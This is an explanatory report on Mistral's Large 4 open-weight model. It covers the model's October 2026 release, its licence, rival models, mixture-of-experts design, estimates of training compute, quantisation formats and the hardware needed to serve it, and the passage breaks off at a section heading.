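# Mistral Large 4: the open-weight release of October 2026

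## What did Mistral release, and when?

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from the French company Mistral AI. It accepts text and images and produces text, including computer code. With about one trillion parameters, it is the company's largest model. Mistral opened a preview to developers on 6 October 2026. On 29 October, after three more weeks of training, it announced that anyone could download the model and run it on their own machines. Mistral offers the model mainly to programmers and cybersecurity teams, and presents it as a European alternative to those from the Chinese developers who have led in open-weight models.

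The model's nickname, Le Chonk, began as a joke among fans. According to the blog post *le chaton fat the model too fat to be true* (2026), Mistral renamed its assistant Le Chat as Vibe in May 2026, and Reddit users who missed the old name invented feline successors. These included "Le Chaton Fat", a fictional model that some versions of the joke credited with more than 30 trillion parameters. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined in. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that company executives said the real model's nickname, internet slang for a very fat cat, was a nod to those fans.

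### Parameters, tokens and open weights

A language model works on tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Most of the calculation is multiplication and addition, and the numbers the model multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. An algorithm sets the parameters during training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each poor prediction the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have done better.

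After training, the parameters are ordinary but very large files. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of that 119-billion-parameter model as 242 gigabytes. Large 4 has nearly nine times as many parameters.

Mistral's documentation for the preview lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active, meaning that they process a given token. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The total therefore overstates how much computation the model does at any moment, and it is a poor measure of the model's skill. Some later descriptions count active parameters differently and give a figure of 52 billion.

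Most of the leading models are available only through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the developer's servers and receive an answer. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer can change the model, refuse a request or end the service, and a government can require it to. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced the American company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

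An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Users can keep a copy, train it further on their own material and decide where their data goes. The hardware needed to run a model of this size is expensive, so many will keep paying somebody else to run it. Mistral cannot recall the copies people already have, even if it publishes a better version of Large 4.

Open-weight and open source mean different things, although the press and AI companies often treat them as synonyms. Mistral's announcement of the preview compared Large 4 with "the strongest open-source models globally" and, later in the same sentence, with other "open-weight" models. Strictly defined, an open-source licence lets anyone use a work for any purpose, including selling it as a service. Many people would add that an AI model is open source only if its developer also discloses enough about the training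 data and code for others to study how the model was made. A model can have open weights without meeting either condition. Large 4 does not meet the first, because a company that wants to offer it as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, therefore calls it open weights rather than open source "in the strict sense".

### Mistral before Large 4

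Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Later that year they released their first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights. It had about seven billion parameters, and Large 4 is well over a hundred times as big. Lample is now chief scientist, and the company says his science team has grown from three people to roughly 300. Nolan notes that Mistral has struggled to keep pace with the American laboratories, and its models have generally trailed theirs.

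Mistral has published weights throughout, but its licence terms have gone back and forth. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, had 123 billion parameters and a licence for research and non-commercial use only. As Willison pointed out at the time in *Mistral Large 2*, businesses had to use the paid API. Large 3 and Small 4 then came out under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use, modification and resale. Mistral returned to its own terms with Medium 3.5, a model of 128 billion parameters. NVIDIA (2026), which distributes a version of that model, lists the licence as Mistral's "Modified MIT", named after another standard permissive licence. Large 4 also has a modified MIT licence, which gives businesses more freedom than they had with Large 2 but less than with Large 3.

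Mistral released Large 4's direct predecessor, Large 3, on 2 December 2025, together with three much smaller models, and described Large 3 as its first mixture-of-experts model since the Mixtral series (Mistral, 2025). Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It could already read images. Mistral published a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning version, which would work through a problem at length before answering, was still to come. On LMArena, a public leaderboard, Large 3 debuted second among open non-reasoning models and sixth among all open models.

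From Large 3 to Large 4, the total number of parameters grew by a little over half and the number of active parameters by about a fifth. The context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, grew from 256,000 tokens to a million. In its documentation for Large 3, Mistral (2025) now lists 31 October 2026 as the model's deprecation date and directs developers to Large 4 for new work. Because Large 3's weights are open, deprecation does not disable the copies that people have downloaded.

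### From the preview to the weights

On 6 October, developers could use Large 4 only through Mistral's API. In its announcement, Mistral promised the weights for the "end of this month". The journalists Franzen and Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, both gave the date as 27 October.

Mistral used the three weeks in between to finish training the model and to test it with developers, security companies and public authorities, some of whom received a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. The company was still running reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favour the attempts that score well. It described its first benchmark results as preliminary and expected them to change.

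Mistral announced the weights on Thursday 29 October, two days after the date given in the press but within the looser timeframe Mistral had publicly promised. Maier counts the release as on schedule.

It is a little less clear what people could download that day. Some reports said that the main file on Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish them, was still marked "upcoming" with a date of 31 October, while a compressed version was already listed. Hugging Face's own pages support the earlier date. *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026), a post on the site's blog, welcomed the model's arrival on 29 October. On the same day the site already listed *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a conversion by Unsloth, an outside group that prepares compressed copies of open models, with instructions for running it. Unsloth must have had the original parameters by then to make the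 conversion, but developers sometimes give such groups the files before a release, so the listing doesn't prove that the public could download them too.

The press accounts of that day agree with Hugging Face's post. Nolan reported that the model was available on the site from Thursday, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, wrote that the weights were there and that Mistral was also releasing a quantised version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits in less memory. If one official version went up before the other, that may explain the conflicting reports. The safest date for the release of the weights is 29 October, though the full-size files may not all have been in place that day.

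The model available for download at the end of October also differed from the preview, because extra training had changed its parameters and its scores. Any result from before 29 October describes the preview, so comparing it with later results for other models can make the released model look better or worse than it is.

### The rivals and the independent tester

Comparisons of Large 4 with other open-weight models return to the same seven names. Five of the seven are Chinese.

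| Model | Maker | Country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | China |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | United States |

Mistral compares Large 4 most often with GLM-5.3, which Nolan says was previously regarded as the best open model in the world. Reflection AI announced Beam on 5 October, a day before Mistral's preview. The charts that Mistral published with the preview also included two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The closed models usually used for comparison are Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

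Many of the scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results into indexes. Its Intelligence Index is a general measure. The Coding Agent Index measures how well a model completes whole software engineering tasks, using tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. The Cyber Index measures how well a model finds security flaws in code, reproduces them to show they are real, and repairs them without breaking anything else.

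Mistral quotes all this alongside its own results and those from evaluations it commissioned, often in charts of the same design. Even the figures from Artificial Analysis need some care. For the preview, Mistral published coding scores that Artificial Analysis had produced privately, before its new test setup was open to the public. Readers should check who ran each test and on which version of the model.

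### What Mistral claims for the model

In its release post, Mistral calls Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding" and places it "among the world's most capable open models overall". To support the coding claim, it cites first place among open-weight models on the tests FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a Coding Agent Index score it calls "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3. It adds that Large 4 reached that score with 47% fewer tokens per task. Customers generally pay by the token, so this is also a claim about cost.

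Mistral says that Large 4 carries out legitimate defensive security work "without unnecessary refusals", and that the safety rules of closed models often obstruct such work. It also reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious security requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding".

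Mistral makes a narrower claim about overall rank. At the preview, it wrote that Large 4 was competitive with the strongest open models anywhere while "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". That second comparison excludes China, where the strongest open models come from. According to Maier, the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, explicitly ranks Large 4 first among Western open-weight models and behind the leading Chinese ones.

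Mistral also says that it trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres. It markets the model as "sovereign AI", by which it means that a company or government can run, adapt and control it without relying on a foreign provider. Stock told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access" to them. He also questioned whether businesses should trust the Chinese alternatives, saying that those models might fall under export controls in future and that someone could alter a model's behaviour so that it leaks a company's secrets.

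## How is the model built and trained?

Large 4's downloadable files contain only the result of its training. Mistral has published the type and number of chips it used and the number of languages in the training data, but much less detail about the data itself. The network's design is easier to describe because Large 4 belongs to a family of very similar models.

### One token's path through the network

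Large 4 is a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Software first splits a text into tokens and looks up each one in a table called the embedding, which holds a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. For Large 3, the machine-learning website ApX lists a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and vectors of 7,168 numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them in an attention step and an expert step.

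Attention brings in information from the rest of the text. From each token's vector, the layer calculates three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means the earlier token is relevant to the current one. The layer converts the totals into weights that add up to one, takes the weighted average of the values and adds the result to the token's vector. This lets a variable's name on line 400 of a computer program pick up information from the line that defined it. The layer does this many times in parallel with different parameters (128 times in Large 3).

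In the expert step, each expert the layer uses multiplies the vector by large tables of parameters and returns a vector of the same length. According to Maier, each token in Large 4 goes through 4 of 128 experts, plus a shared expert that every token uses.

A part called the router selects the four. It holds one vector of parameters for each of the 128 experts and multiplies the token's vector by each of them, which gives 128 scores. It keeps the four experts with the highest scores, and the other 124 do no work for this token in this layer. If x is the token's vector, S the shared expert, E₁ to E₄ the selected experts and s₁ to s₄ their scores, the usual formula for the output y is:

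y = x + S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + g₃E₃(x) + g₄E₄(x)

where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

For example, scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 give weights g₁ to g₄ of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. Developers vary the details, such as the function that calculates the weights, and Mistral's documentation does not specify which version Large 4 uses.

The next layer repeats both steps with its own attention, router and experts. After the last layer, an output layer multiplies the vector by a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, which the software converts into a probability.

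Mistral calls the design "granular", meaning each layer has many fairly small experts instead of a few big ones. Its first mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, used two of eight experts for each token, which allows 28 pairs. Mistral Large 4 uses four of 128, which allows about 10.7 million combinations in each layer.

The word "expert" is a little misleading. CometAPI's *What is Mistral Large 3* says the large parameter total gives the model room to "store diverse specialties", but those specialties may not be subjects such as law or chemistry. When Mistral's researchers examined Mixtral, they found no obvious sorting by subject. The router's choices followed syntax more closely, such as the indentation in computer code.

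### What the experts save and what they cost

A network performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. With 52 billion active parameters, Large 4 needs about 104 billion operations per token, plus the work of comparing the token with earlier ones. If it used all 1.05 trillion parameters for every token, it would need 2.1 trillion operations, about 20 times as many. Mistral Large 2 used all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, so Large 4 does less than half as much arithmetic per token, although it has more than eight times as many parameters.

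Training costs fall in the same proportion, so a developer can train on far more text for the same money. The resulting model is generally weaker than one that uses all one trillion parameters for every token, but stronger than an ordinary model with 52 billion parameters.

None of this saves memory. The next token may need any of the 128 experts, so a machine has to keep all of them ready, and at one byte per parameter they take up more than a terabyte. The chips read only about a twentieth of the parameters to process a single token, but busy servers lose part of this advantage. If a server processes 100 tokens from different users together, and the router spreads them at random, about 96% of the experts in a layer will have at least one token to process. The chips then read nearly all the parameters, though only once for the whole batch.

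The router also has to distribute tokens fairly evenly among the experts, which training does not ensure by itself. Early on, a few experts will happen to do slightly better than the others. The router sends them more tokens, so they improve faster and then receive still more. Without a correction, many of the 128 experts would hardly learn anything, and billions of the model's parameters would be useless.

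Dividing tokens unevenly among experts also wastes time. Developers place different experts on different chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip has finished. In a batch of one million tokens, each expert should receive 31,250 on average. If one expert receives twice that number, its chip takes about twice as long to finish that step, while the other chips wait.

Developers commonly correct uneven use of experts in one of two ways. They can add a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises, but a strong penalty pushes tokens towards experts that suit them less well. Or they can slightly raise the scores of underused experts when the router selects experts, and leave those adjustments out when calculating the weights for the experts' outputs. Mistral does not state in its documentation which method it used for Large 4.

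### Where the trillion parameters are

The published totals are enough to estimate the size of an expert. Let A be the part of the model that every token uses, and B the size of one expert, added up over all the layers. Assume that all experts are the same size. In billions of parameters:

A + 128B = 1,050 (the whole model)

A + 4B = 52 (the active part)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 124B = 998, where B is the size of one expert in billions of parameters. Each expert therefore has about 8 billion parameters, and the part of the model that every token uses has about 20 billion. The 128 experts together have about 1.03 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model.

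The shared expert probably accounts for 8 billion of the 20 billion parameters, if it is the same size as the other experts. The embedding and the output layer account for about 3 billion. Mistral says the part that processes images has 1.6 billion. If the total includes that part, about 7 billion remain for attention, the routers and any layers without experts.

Large 3 can be used to test this calculation because more of its dimensions are public. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists 673 billion parameters for the language model, 39 billion of them active. The model has 128 experts and uses four per token, so the same subtraction gives 5.11 billion parameters per expert.

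The parameters in each expert can be counted directly from the dimensions that ApX lists. In each layer of Large 3, an expert of this type consists of three tables of 7,168 by 4,096 numbers, or 88 million parameters in total. If all 61 layers had 128 such experts, the experts would add up to 688 billion parameters, more than the entire language model, so a few layers must have none. If 58 layers have experts, each expert has 5.11 billion parameters across those layers, the same figure the subtraction gives.

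Nearly all the parameters added between Large 3 and Large 4 went into the experts. Each expert grew from about 5 billion to about 8 billion parameters, while the part of the model that every token uses stayed at roughly 20 billion. Mistral may have added layers, made the experts in each layer bigger, or both. If each layer's part of an expert is the same size as in Large 3, 8 billion parameters would fill about 91 layers.

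The two figures for active parameters, 49 and 52 billion, describe the same network. Unsloth and Maier both say that the higher figure includes the embedding and the output layer. Either figure is defensible. Counting the whole embedding as active exaggerates the work, because the software reads only one row of this lookup table for each token, but the output layer does multiply the vector by its entire table whenever the model produces a token. For the subtraction above, 52 billion is the right figure, because the total of 1.05 trillion should also include both tables.

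Sources also give different active parameter counts for Mistral's smaller model. The personal notes *Mistral Small 4* give 6 billion, or 8 billion with the embedding and output layers, while *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide to running the model with vLLM's software, gives 6.5 billion. A difference of a billion or two doesn't necessarily mean that sources describe different models.

### Layers, images and long texts

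When Mistral announced the preview, it put off further details of the architecture until it released the weights. Its documentation gives the totals, but not the number of layers or the type of attention. The configuration file that accompanies the weights contains the exact values, since software needs them to run the model. The two models most closely related to Large 4 show what the rest is probably like.

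| | Small 4 | Large 3 | Large 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 119 billion | 675 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Experts used per token | 4 + 1 shared | 4 + 1 shared | 4 + 1 shared |
| Layers | 36 | 61 | not in the documentation |
| Numbers per vector | 4,096 | 7,168 | not in the documentation |
| Advertised context | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

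The layer count and vector length for Small 4 are the default settings in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, a code documentation page for the Mistral 4 family. Large 4 must use much larger values.

According to NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.model*, the family uses multi-head latent attention, which the code adapts from DeepSeek's V3 model. Ordinary attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory because every new token needs them. Latent attention stores one short compressed vector per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In Large 3, this vector has 512 numbers, compared with 32,768 for full keys and values. At two bytes per number, a million-token text takes about 65 gigabytes instead of more than four terabytes, excluding a small extra part that records position. Large 4 probably uses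 latent attention too, since it closely follows its relatives in other respects, but Mistral's documentation does not confirm this.

A separate network, the vision encoder, turns images into vectors. Small 4's encoder, according to vLLM, follows the design of Pixtral, an earlier Mistral model, and cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of 1,120 by 840 pixels would give 80 × 60 = 4,800 squares. The encoder turns each square into a vector and compares the squares with one another, much as attention compares words. A further step converts the results to the vector length that the language model uses, often after merging neighbouring squares to reduce their number. The resulting vectors then pass through the same layers as the text. Large 4's encoder has 1.6 billion parameters, down from 2.5 billion in Large 3's.

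Unsloth gives Large 4's maximum context as 1,048,576 tokens. A context that long requires both enough memory and a way to track the order of tokens, which attention alone ignores. Most current models, including Large 3, encode order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them. A model trained on short passages then performs poorly on long ones, because the longer distances produce angles that never occurred in training.

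For Small 4, Mistral handled this with YaRN, which slows part of the rotation so that much longer distances stay within the range of angles seen in training. vLLM describes a base length of about 8,000 tokens, stretched 128 times. If the exact figure is 8,192, the maximum is 1,048,576 tokens, the same as Large 4's. The match suggests that Mistral used the same method for both, but the evidence is weak because 1,048,576 is a power of two and a natural choice for any developer. NVIDIA's code for the family also contains an adjustment that sharpens attention at later positions, where its weights would otherwise be spread too thinly over many tokens.

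A maximum of this kind shows how much text the model accepts but doesn't measure how well the model uses it. Small 4's configuration, for example, allows a million positions, but the model's advertised limit is about a quarter of that.

### The main training run

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, starting with random parameters rather than those of Large 3 or another company's model. Mistral advertises this as "clear lineage from inception to release", because a model built on somebody else's weights can inherit flaws that are hard to find. In the main run, the model learned to predict the next token. Mistral then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which continued during October.

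Mistral says it used 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs for the main run. These are Nvidia chips that perform the calculations alongside a conventional processor. Franzen writes that the run took roughly two months on 4,000 of them, which looks like a rounded version of Mistral's figure, and the 5% difference hardly affects any estimate. Mistral used just over a quarter more chips than for Large 3, but a Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as the older H200, so the cluster's top speed roughly tripled.

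The announcement does not name the European country that housed the chips or specify the power supply, but the number of chips gives a rough estimate of the power used. Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell systems in racks of 72 GPUs that draw about 120 to 130 kilowatts. Mistral would have needed 53 such racks, which together draw between six and seven megawatts. With cooling and other equipment, the total was probably a little under ten megawatts.

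Mistral says that a "significant share" of the training data was multilingual and that the data covered more than 160 languages, including all the official languages of the European Union. It does not give the share or the amount of text in each language, which may be tiny for many of them. Unsloth tags its copy of the model with only 39 languages. Because the figure of 160 describes only the training data, users of less common languages would need to test the model themselves.

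Mistral also says in the announcement that it worked with companies in finance, engineering, logistics, pharmaceuticals and other industries "to train ML4", using Forge, the training system it sells to customers. It doesn't explain there whether these companies supplied data, designed practice tasks or judged results. It also doesn't give the number of training tokens, the sources of the text and images, or the proportion of the data that other AI models generated. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* likewise lists the method of collecting that earlier model's training data as "Undisclosed". People who download Large 4 can inspect every parameter, but they can't repeat the training or check what material Mistral used.

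### How much computation did the run take?

Mistral's announcement of the preview gives no total for the computation. Franzen notes that comparisons with competitors are difficult in any case, because developers do not publish complete figures on a common basis. A rough estimate is still possible:

operations = number of GPUs × peak speed of each × utilisation × seconds

There are 3,800 GPUs, and two months, taken as 60 days, is 5.18 million seconds. The peak speed depends on how precisely the chips store numbers during training. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Mistral did not specify in its announcement which precision it used.

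Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and a mixture-of-experts model adds to the traffic between chips because tokens must be sent to the chip that holds the right expert. Large training runs with 16-bit numbers commonly reach 30% to 40%. Utilisation is usually lower with 8-bit numbers, because they speed up the arithmetic without reducing the time spent waiting.

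| Number format | Peak speed per GPU (operations per second) | Utilisation | Total operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 20% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 30% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

These assumptions give a range of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations if the main run used the whole cluster for the full two months. Breakdowns, restarts and test runs would lower the total.

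The amount of training text provides a second check on the compute estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out how to improve the parameters. With 52 billion active parameters, 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough for about 64 trillion tokens, and the full range corresponds to 32 to 96 trillion. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for V3, a mixture-of-experts model from late 2024 with 671 billion parameters. Developers have used more data since then, but 96 trillion tokens would be an extraordinary amount, so the lower half of the range is more plausible.

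The true figure could be below 10²⁵, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If Mistral used 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the main run would have taken about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

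## What hardware does it take to run the model?

Running Large 4 at full quality takes a server with at least four of Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs, and usually eight, or comparable chips from AMD. Heavily compressed versions run on a few expensive workstations, but even the smallest needs several times more memory than an ordinary desktop computer has, and memory is a bigger obstacle than processing speed.

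### Why every expert has to be loaded

The router picks experts only when a token reaches each layer, so the software can't fetch them in advance. Keeping all the experts in the server's ordinary memory and copying each one to the GPU on request would be far too slow. At one byte per parameter, the four experts for a single token add up to about 32 gigabytes. Vultr's *NVIDIA HGX B200*, a cloud company's guide to Nvidia's B200 GPU, gives the chip's memory speed as 8 terabytes per second, so the GPU can read 32 gigabytes from its own memory in four milliseconds. The usual connection between a GPU and the rest of the server carries about 64 gigabytes per second, so copying the experts over it would take half a second for every token.

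GLM-5.3, Large 4's main rival, has the same problem. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) describes running it on two linked DGX Stations, workstations with data-centre chips, because one station cannot hold all the weights.

### The size of the weights

The size of the weights is 1.05 trillion parameters times the bytes each one takes. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists the files on Hugging Face, and their sizes closely match this calculation.

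| Version | Bits per parameter | Calculated size | Published size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 16 | 2.10 TB | 2.1 TB |
| FP8, Mistral's main release | 8 | 1.05 TB | 1.06 TB |
| NVFP4, Mistral's compressed release | 4.5 for the experts, 8 for the rest | 600 GB | 610 GB |
| MXFP4, made with AMD's tools | 4.25 for the experts, 8 for the rest | 567 GB | 578 GB |

The two compressed versions need more than four bits per parameter because they also store scaling factors. The whole model would take about 590 gigabytes in NVFP4, but Mistral converted only the experts, which hold 98% of the parameters, and left the other layers in FP8. The published files are all about 10 gigabytes larger than calculated, probably because a few sensitive parts use 16 bits per parameter.

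Some programs need the model in a 16-bit format. Outside groups made the 16-bit version by copying the 8-bit numbers from Mistral's main release into the larger format, so it is no more accurate than that release.

The next table subtracts the published sizes from the memory of common machines. The figures for four GPUs are half those for eight.

| Machine | GPU memory | Left with FP8 weights | Left with 4-bit weights |
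| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × Nvidia B200 | 720 GB | does not fit | 110 GB |
| 4 × Nvidia B300 | 1,050 GB | does not fit | 440 GB |
| 8 × Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 68 GB | 518 GB |
| 8 × Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | 380 GB | 830 GB |
| 8 × Nvidia B300 | 2,100 GB | 1,040 GB | 1,490 GB |
| 8 × AMD MI350X | 2,300 GB | 1,240 GB | 1,720 GB |

Stanciuc reported that the quantised version runs on four B200 or B300 GPUs. It should fit in their memory, but four B200s would have little left over. The guides that Digital Matters consulted confirm the NVFP4 version only on eight B200s. They also split the FP8 version across sixteen H200s because eight, although they can hold it, leave only 68 gigabytes of working space, which is too little for a busy server.

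Running the model also takes slightly more memory than the file sizes suggest. According to the instructions for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the weights of the NVFP4 version take up about 76 GiB per GPU when split across eight GPUs. That adds up to about 653 gigabytes, 43 more than the file, probably because each GPU keeps its own copy of some shared parts.

### How NVFP4 stores a number in four bits

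Four bits can represent 16 values. In NVFP4, a number format from Nvidia, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most of a model's parameters are much smaller than these numbers, and their typical size varies across the network. The format therefore divides the parameters into blocks of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale with each block. The GPU multiplies each 4-bit value by its block's scale to approximate the original parameter.

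Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.12. The scale is then 0.02, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. A parameter of 0.047 becomes 0.047 / 0.02 = 2.35, which rounds to 2, and the GPU later reads it as 0.04. A parameter of 0.013 becomes 0.65, which rounds to 0.5, and the GPU reads it as 0.01.

If the same block also contained a parameter of 1.2, the scale would have to be 0.2, and both of the smaller parameters would round to zero. Small blocks limit this damage because an unusually large parameter affects only the 15 others in its block. Each block of 16 needs eight extra bits for its scale, or half a bit per parameter. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32, which saves some memory but means that one large parameter affects more of the others. NVFP4 also has a second scale for each whole table of parameters, which keeps the block scales within the range eight bits can represent.

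Mistral reports no loss of accuracy for the NVFP4 version of Large 4 against the FP8 version on the tests in its model card, according to Digital Matters. In its instructions for running Large 3 in vLLM, Mistral generally recommends NVFP4 but advises switching to FP8 for texts of more than 64,000 tokens, where performance dropped. It also mentions slightly worse results on images, probably because the developers had tuned the scales mainly on text. Coding agents often go past 64,000 tokens, so anyone who plans to use Large 4 that way should compare the two versions on long tasks first.

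The B200 and B300 can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. For Large 3, vLLM could also run NVFP4 weights on older GPUs, using a slower method that saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. If that works for Large 4 too, eight H200s would have plenty of memory, but four would have only 564 gigabytes in total, which is 46 too few. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) notes that readers of the forum Hacker News asked about running the model on four H200s.

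### Memory for the text itself

Besides the weights, the machine needs space for the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of each user's text. All users share one copy of the weights, but each conversation has its own cache, which grows with every token.

The cloud company Lyceum advises customers to choose GPUs by how much memory is left after loading the weights. It gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, an older Meta model that fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs in 16-bit form but leaves room for only about two long requests at a time.

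The size of the cache depends on the number of layers and the type of attention, so a rough estimate for Large 4 has to borrow from related models. Assume latent attention with the same compressed vector of 512 numbers as in Large 3, plus the 64 numbers for position in DeepSeek's original design. At two bytes per number:

cache per token = (512 + 64) × 2 bytes × number of layers

This is about 70 kilobytes per token if the model has 61 layers, as Large 3 does, and about 105 kilobytes if it has 91, the higher estimate from the size of the experts.

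The table shows how many texts a four-GPU machine could hold at once if the software is allowed to use 95% of the GPU memory and the weights take about 627 gigabytes, including duplicated parts. That would leave roughly 60 gigabytes on four B200s and 370 on four B300s.

| Length of each text | Cache per text | Texts on 4 × B200 | Texts on 4 × B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens (a short conversation) | 0.14–0.21 GB | about 290–430 | about 1,800–2,600 |
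| 131,072 tokens (a long coding session) | 9–14 GB | 4–6 | 26–40 |
| 1,048,576 tokens (the maximum) | 74–110 GB | none | 3–5 |

On this estimate, four B200s could serve a few hundred short chats at once, but only a handful of developers with coding agents. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers would halve its size and make room for one text of maximum length. Four B300s would have much more room for the cache. In the first row, the chips would probably become too slow for users before the memory ran out.

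The table also assumes that the four GPUs divide the cache among them, which latent attention makes harder. Each GPU usually handles some of the comparisons that an attention layer makes in parallel. With latent attention, all of those comparisons need the same compressed vector, so each GPU would hold a full copy of the cache, and the machine could serve only a quarter as many texts. Decode-context parallelism avoids the copies by assigning different tokens to different GPUs. CodeReport Global reports that Hugging Face's sample configuration for Large 4 uses this technique, which fits the assumption that the model has latent attention.

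The same configuration runs the NVFP4 version on eight GPUs and limits each request to 131,072 tokens, with at most 16 requests at once. By the estimate above, 16 requests of that length need 150 to 220 gigabytes, well under half of what eight B200s would have available, so the limits look like cautious starting values. The configuration also turns on prefix caching, which reuses stored data when requests begin with the same text, such as the instructions and files a coding agent resends at every step.

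### Serving programs and speed

Large 4 works with several programs that load the weights, divide the work among the GPUs and process many users' requests together. CodeReport Global lists vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's NIM for servers, and llama.cpp for individual machines. Large 3 had fewer options at first. Nvidia's table of compatible software for it included vLLM and SGLang but not llama.cpp.

Correct settings are especially important for coding agents. The model writes its tool calls in a special format, and the server needs matching software, called a parser, to recognise them. CodeReport Global warns that without the right parser, an agent's tool calls can fail even when ordinary answers look fine.

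CodeReport Global did not run the model, and Mistral's documentation gives no figure in tokens per second, but memory bandwidth sets an upper limit. For one user, the NVFP4 version has to read about 38 gigabytes per token, 18 for the four experts and 20 for the part that every token uses. Four B200s together read 32 terabytes per second, so they cannot produce more than about 840 tokens per second. Real speeds will be much lower because the GPUs also have to exchange results in every layer and wait for one another.

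With 100 users, the server reads nearly all the experts at each step, about 575 gigabytes, which takes 18 milliseconds. Each user then gets at most 55 tokens per second, but the machine produces up to 5,500 in total. This is why large services can run the model much more cheaply than someone whose private server sits idle most of the day.

Speculative decoding can raise the speed further. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass (vLLM, 2026, *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs*). The large model keeps only the proposals before the first one it rejects, so output quality stays the same. If the draft model proposes three tokens and the large model accepts each with 80% probability, a pass yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 tokens on average instead of one.

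The gain would be smaller for a mixture-of-experts model with few users. Checking four positions at once uses about 15 different experts if the router chooses at random, so the GPUs read 2.3 times as much data and the output rises by only about a quarter. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, which would reduce the extra reading. In vLLM's tests on other models, the benefit varied with the model, the draft method and the type of work. Mistral's documentation lists no draft model for Large 4, so operators may have to train their own.

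### What the smaller versions lose

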